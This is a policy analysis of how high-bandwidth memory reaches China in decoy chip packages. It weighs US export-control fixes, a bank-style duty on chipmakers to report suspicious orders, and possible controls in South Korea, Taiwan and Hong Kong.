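BIS could also treat HBM as it treated finished AI chips in November 2026, when it extended the licence requirement for them to five more countries. Morrison Foerster describes an exclusion for customers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transactions. With the same exclusion, a wider requirement for HBM would mostly not affect American companies' packaging work in Malaysia. It would not address packaging in Taiwan or South Korea, where the smugglers can also go.

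American politicians have asked for tighter checks on processors at this stage. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two senators, one from each party, urged the administration to stop contract manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Their request would not affect decoys, which are not advanced AI chips, even if the firm ordering them had a Chinese parent.

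For the memory makers, this is probably a good time for such a rule, because memory is scarce and they lose few sales by turning away an unknown design firm. They would mind the rule more once memory is plentiful again.

### Warning signs and liability

A list of warning signs needs no new licence requirement, and BIS could publish one quickly. It would need to cover more than the easily removed memory that Grunewald and Akula had in mind, for example:

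- The memory in a package costs many times more than the processor.
- The designer has no software for the chip. A customer cannot use a new server processor without it.
- The designer orders thousands of packages without first testing a small batch, or asks the packaging firm not to test the connection to the memory.
- The finished packages all go to a trading company in Hong Kong.

None of these signs proves smuggling, and an innocent start-up could match one or two. But a packaging firm that ignored several published warning signs could hardly claim later that it had no reason for suspicion. A careful smuggler can also read the list and avoid some of the signs by writing some basic software, paying for a small test batch and shipping the packages through Singapore first.

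Some people want to go further and give chip companies duties like those of banks. Schneier on Security's *It’s Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up* points out that banks verify who their customers are and what they do, turn criminals away, and report certain activities to the authorities. Large banks often employ thousands of people to do this because the fines are heavy.

In November 2026 Bong Young-shik of Yonsei University in Seoul told the South Korean broadcaster YTN that US officials were discussing a similar system for chip companies, according to EconoTimes' *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap* (2026). This is weak evidence that a rule is coming, because the account is second-hand and includes no named official or details of a draft, and no US agency seems to have published a proposal.

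The idea fits the mood in Washington that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was speaking about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US agents suspected of smuggling NVIDIA chips into China. Megaspeed denies it. *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying the real question was "Did Nvidia know their client". He wanted anyone responsible at NVIDIA to answer for it.

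The most useful banking rule to borrow would be the duty to report. US banks have to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury even when they aren't certain of a crime. At present, if SK hynix turns away a suspicious design firm, the firm can try Samsung the next day. If memory makers and packaging firms had to report suspicious orders to BIS, the agency could notice one firm approaching several suppliers, or one packaging firm attracting many suspicious design firms. This could help catch smuggling at the first two steps of the route, the order for memory and the packaging.

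But a bank can watch an account for years, while SK hynix can't track a stack once the buyer has it. Strict liability for where the memory ends up would punish companies for events they could not observe, and might lead them to sell only to very large customers. A duty to check and report would be fairer. An industry official quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for South Korean chipmakers* (2026) expected tighter US controls to force Korean companies "to do more to track where their products end up". The newspaper also warned of higher costs and delayed shipments.

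More duties would do little without enforcement. A member of the US House of Representatives has called on the government to enforce the existing rule requiring chipmakers to check their customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

The Commerce Department, to which BIS belongs, would have to write any of these rules, and it may not be eager. BNN Bloomberg's *Bessent blames Lutnick’s U.S. Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured adding Megaspeed to an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen". But PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that on 20 November, a day after the remote-access rule took effect, he said "the proper chip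 restrictions are in place". He was talking about NVIDIA's processors, but the remark makes a quick change to the memory rules seem unlikely. Companies that want a change can still ask for it in their comments on the November rule, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong

American rules are hard to enforce on a route that doesn't pass through the United States. Customs officers in South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong could open the packages, but they need a reason under their own law.

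South Korea could add HBM to its list of strategic items. Its officials could then require permits, question design firms and prosecute smugglers at home. The listing would also make extradition to the United States easier. It is less likely to come from an international agreement, because the Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member. Seoul would have to act on its own or with a few partners.

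South Korea has reasons to hesitate over controlling HBM. Samsung and SK hynix both have large factories in China and need US permission to bring in American equipment for them. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can’t succeed without South Korea*, describes a dispute over SK hynix's plant in Dalian, which makes flash memory for storage. The company wanted to expand production there to help pay for an investment of up to $45 billion in New York. The US Commerce Department was reluctant to let it import the machines because it feared they would increase or improve production in China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times then urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. South Korea might agree more readily to control HBM if Washington gave Samsung and SK hynix more certainty about their Chinese factories, where they make other kinds of memory.

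In June 2026, Taiwanese officials were considering going further by restricting AI chip sales to all customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). The aim was to give the authorities more legal means to stop the diversion of goods such as servers with NVIDIA chips. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) adds that Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, and that its leaders were uneasy about restricting an industry so important to the economy.

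These restrictions would stop decoys only if Taiwan wrote them more carefully than BIS wrote its own. If Taiwan copied 3A090, it would also copy the exclusion for co-packaged chips, and a weak processor with eight stacks could leave Taiwan as freely as before. A Taiwanese rule that counted the HBM in each package would stop the shipments even if BIS never changed its own rule. The smugglers could still have the packaging done in South Korea or South-East Asia, so Taiwan would bear the burden while part of the trade moved elsewhere.

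An inspection would help most in Hong Kong, because the reported packages all pass through it, though one is also least likely there. Hong Kong customs officers may stop an undeclared load, but they have no duty to find out whether the memory inside needed an American licence.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the United States to relax its HBM controls as part of a trade deal. Bong said that tighter American chip controls could lead China to restrict exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers in many countries need. BIS could present a change to the co-packaging note as a repair to an existing ban, but China might still treat it as a new restriction.

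If Washington granted the Chinese request, the decoy trade would soon end, because buyers could order undamaged stacks directly from Samsung and SK hynix. China would then get far more HBM than couriers could carry across the border, and its chipmakers could finish many of the processors that now lack memory.
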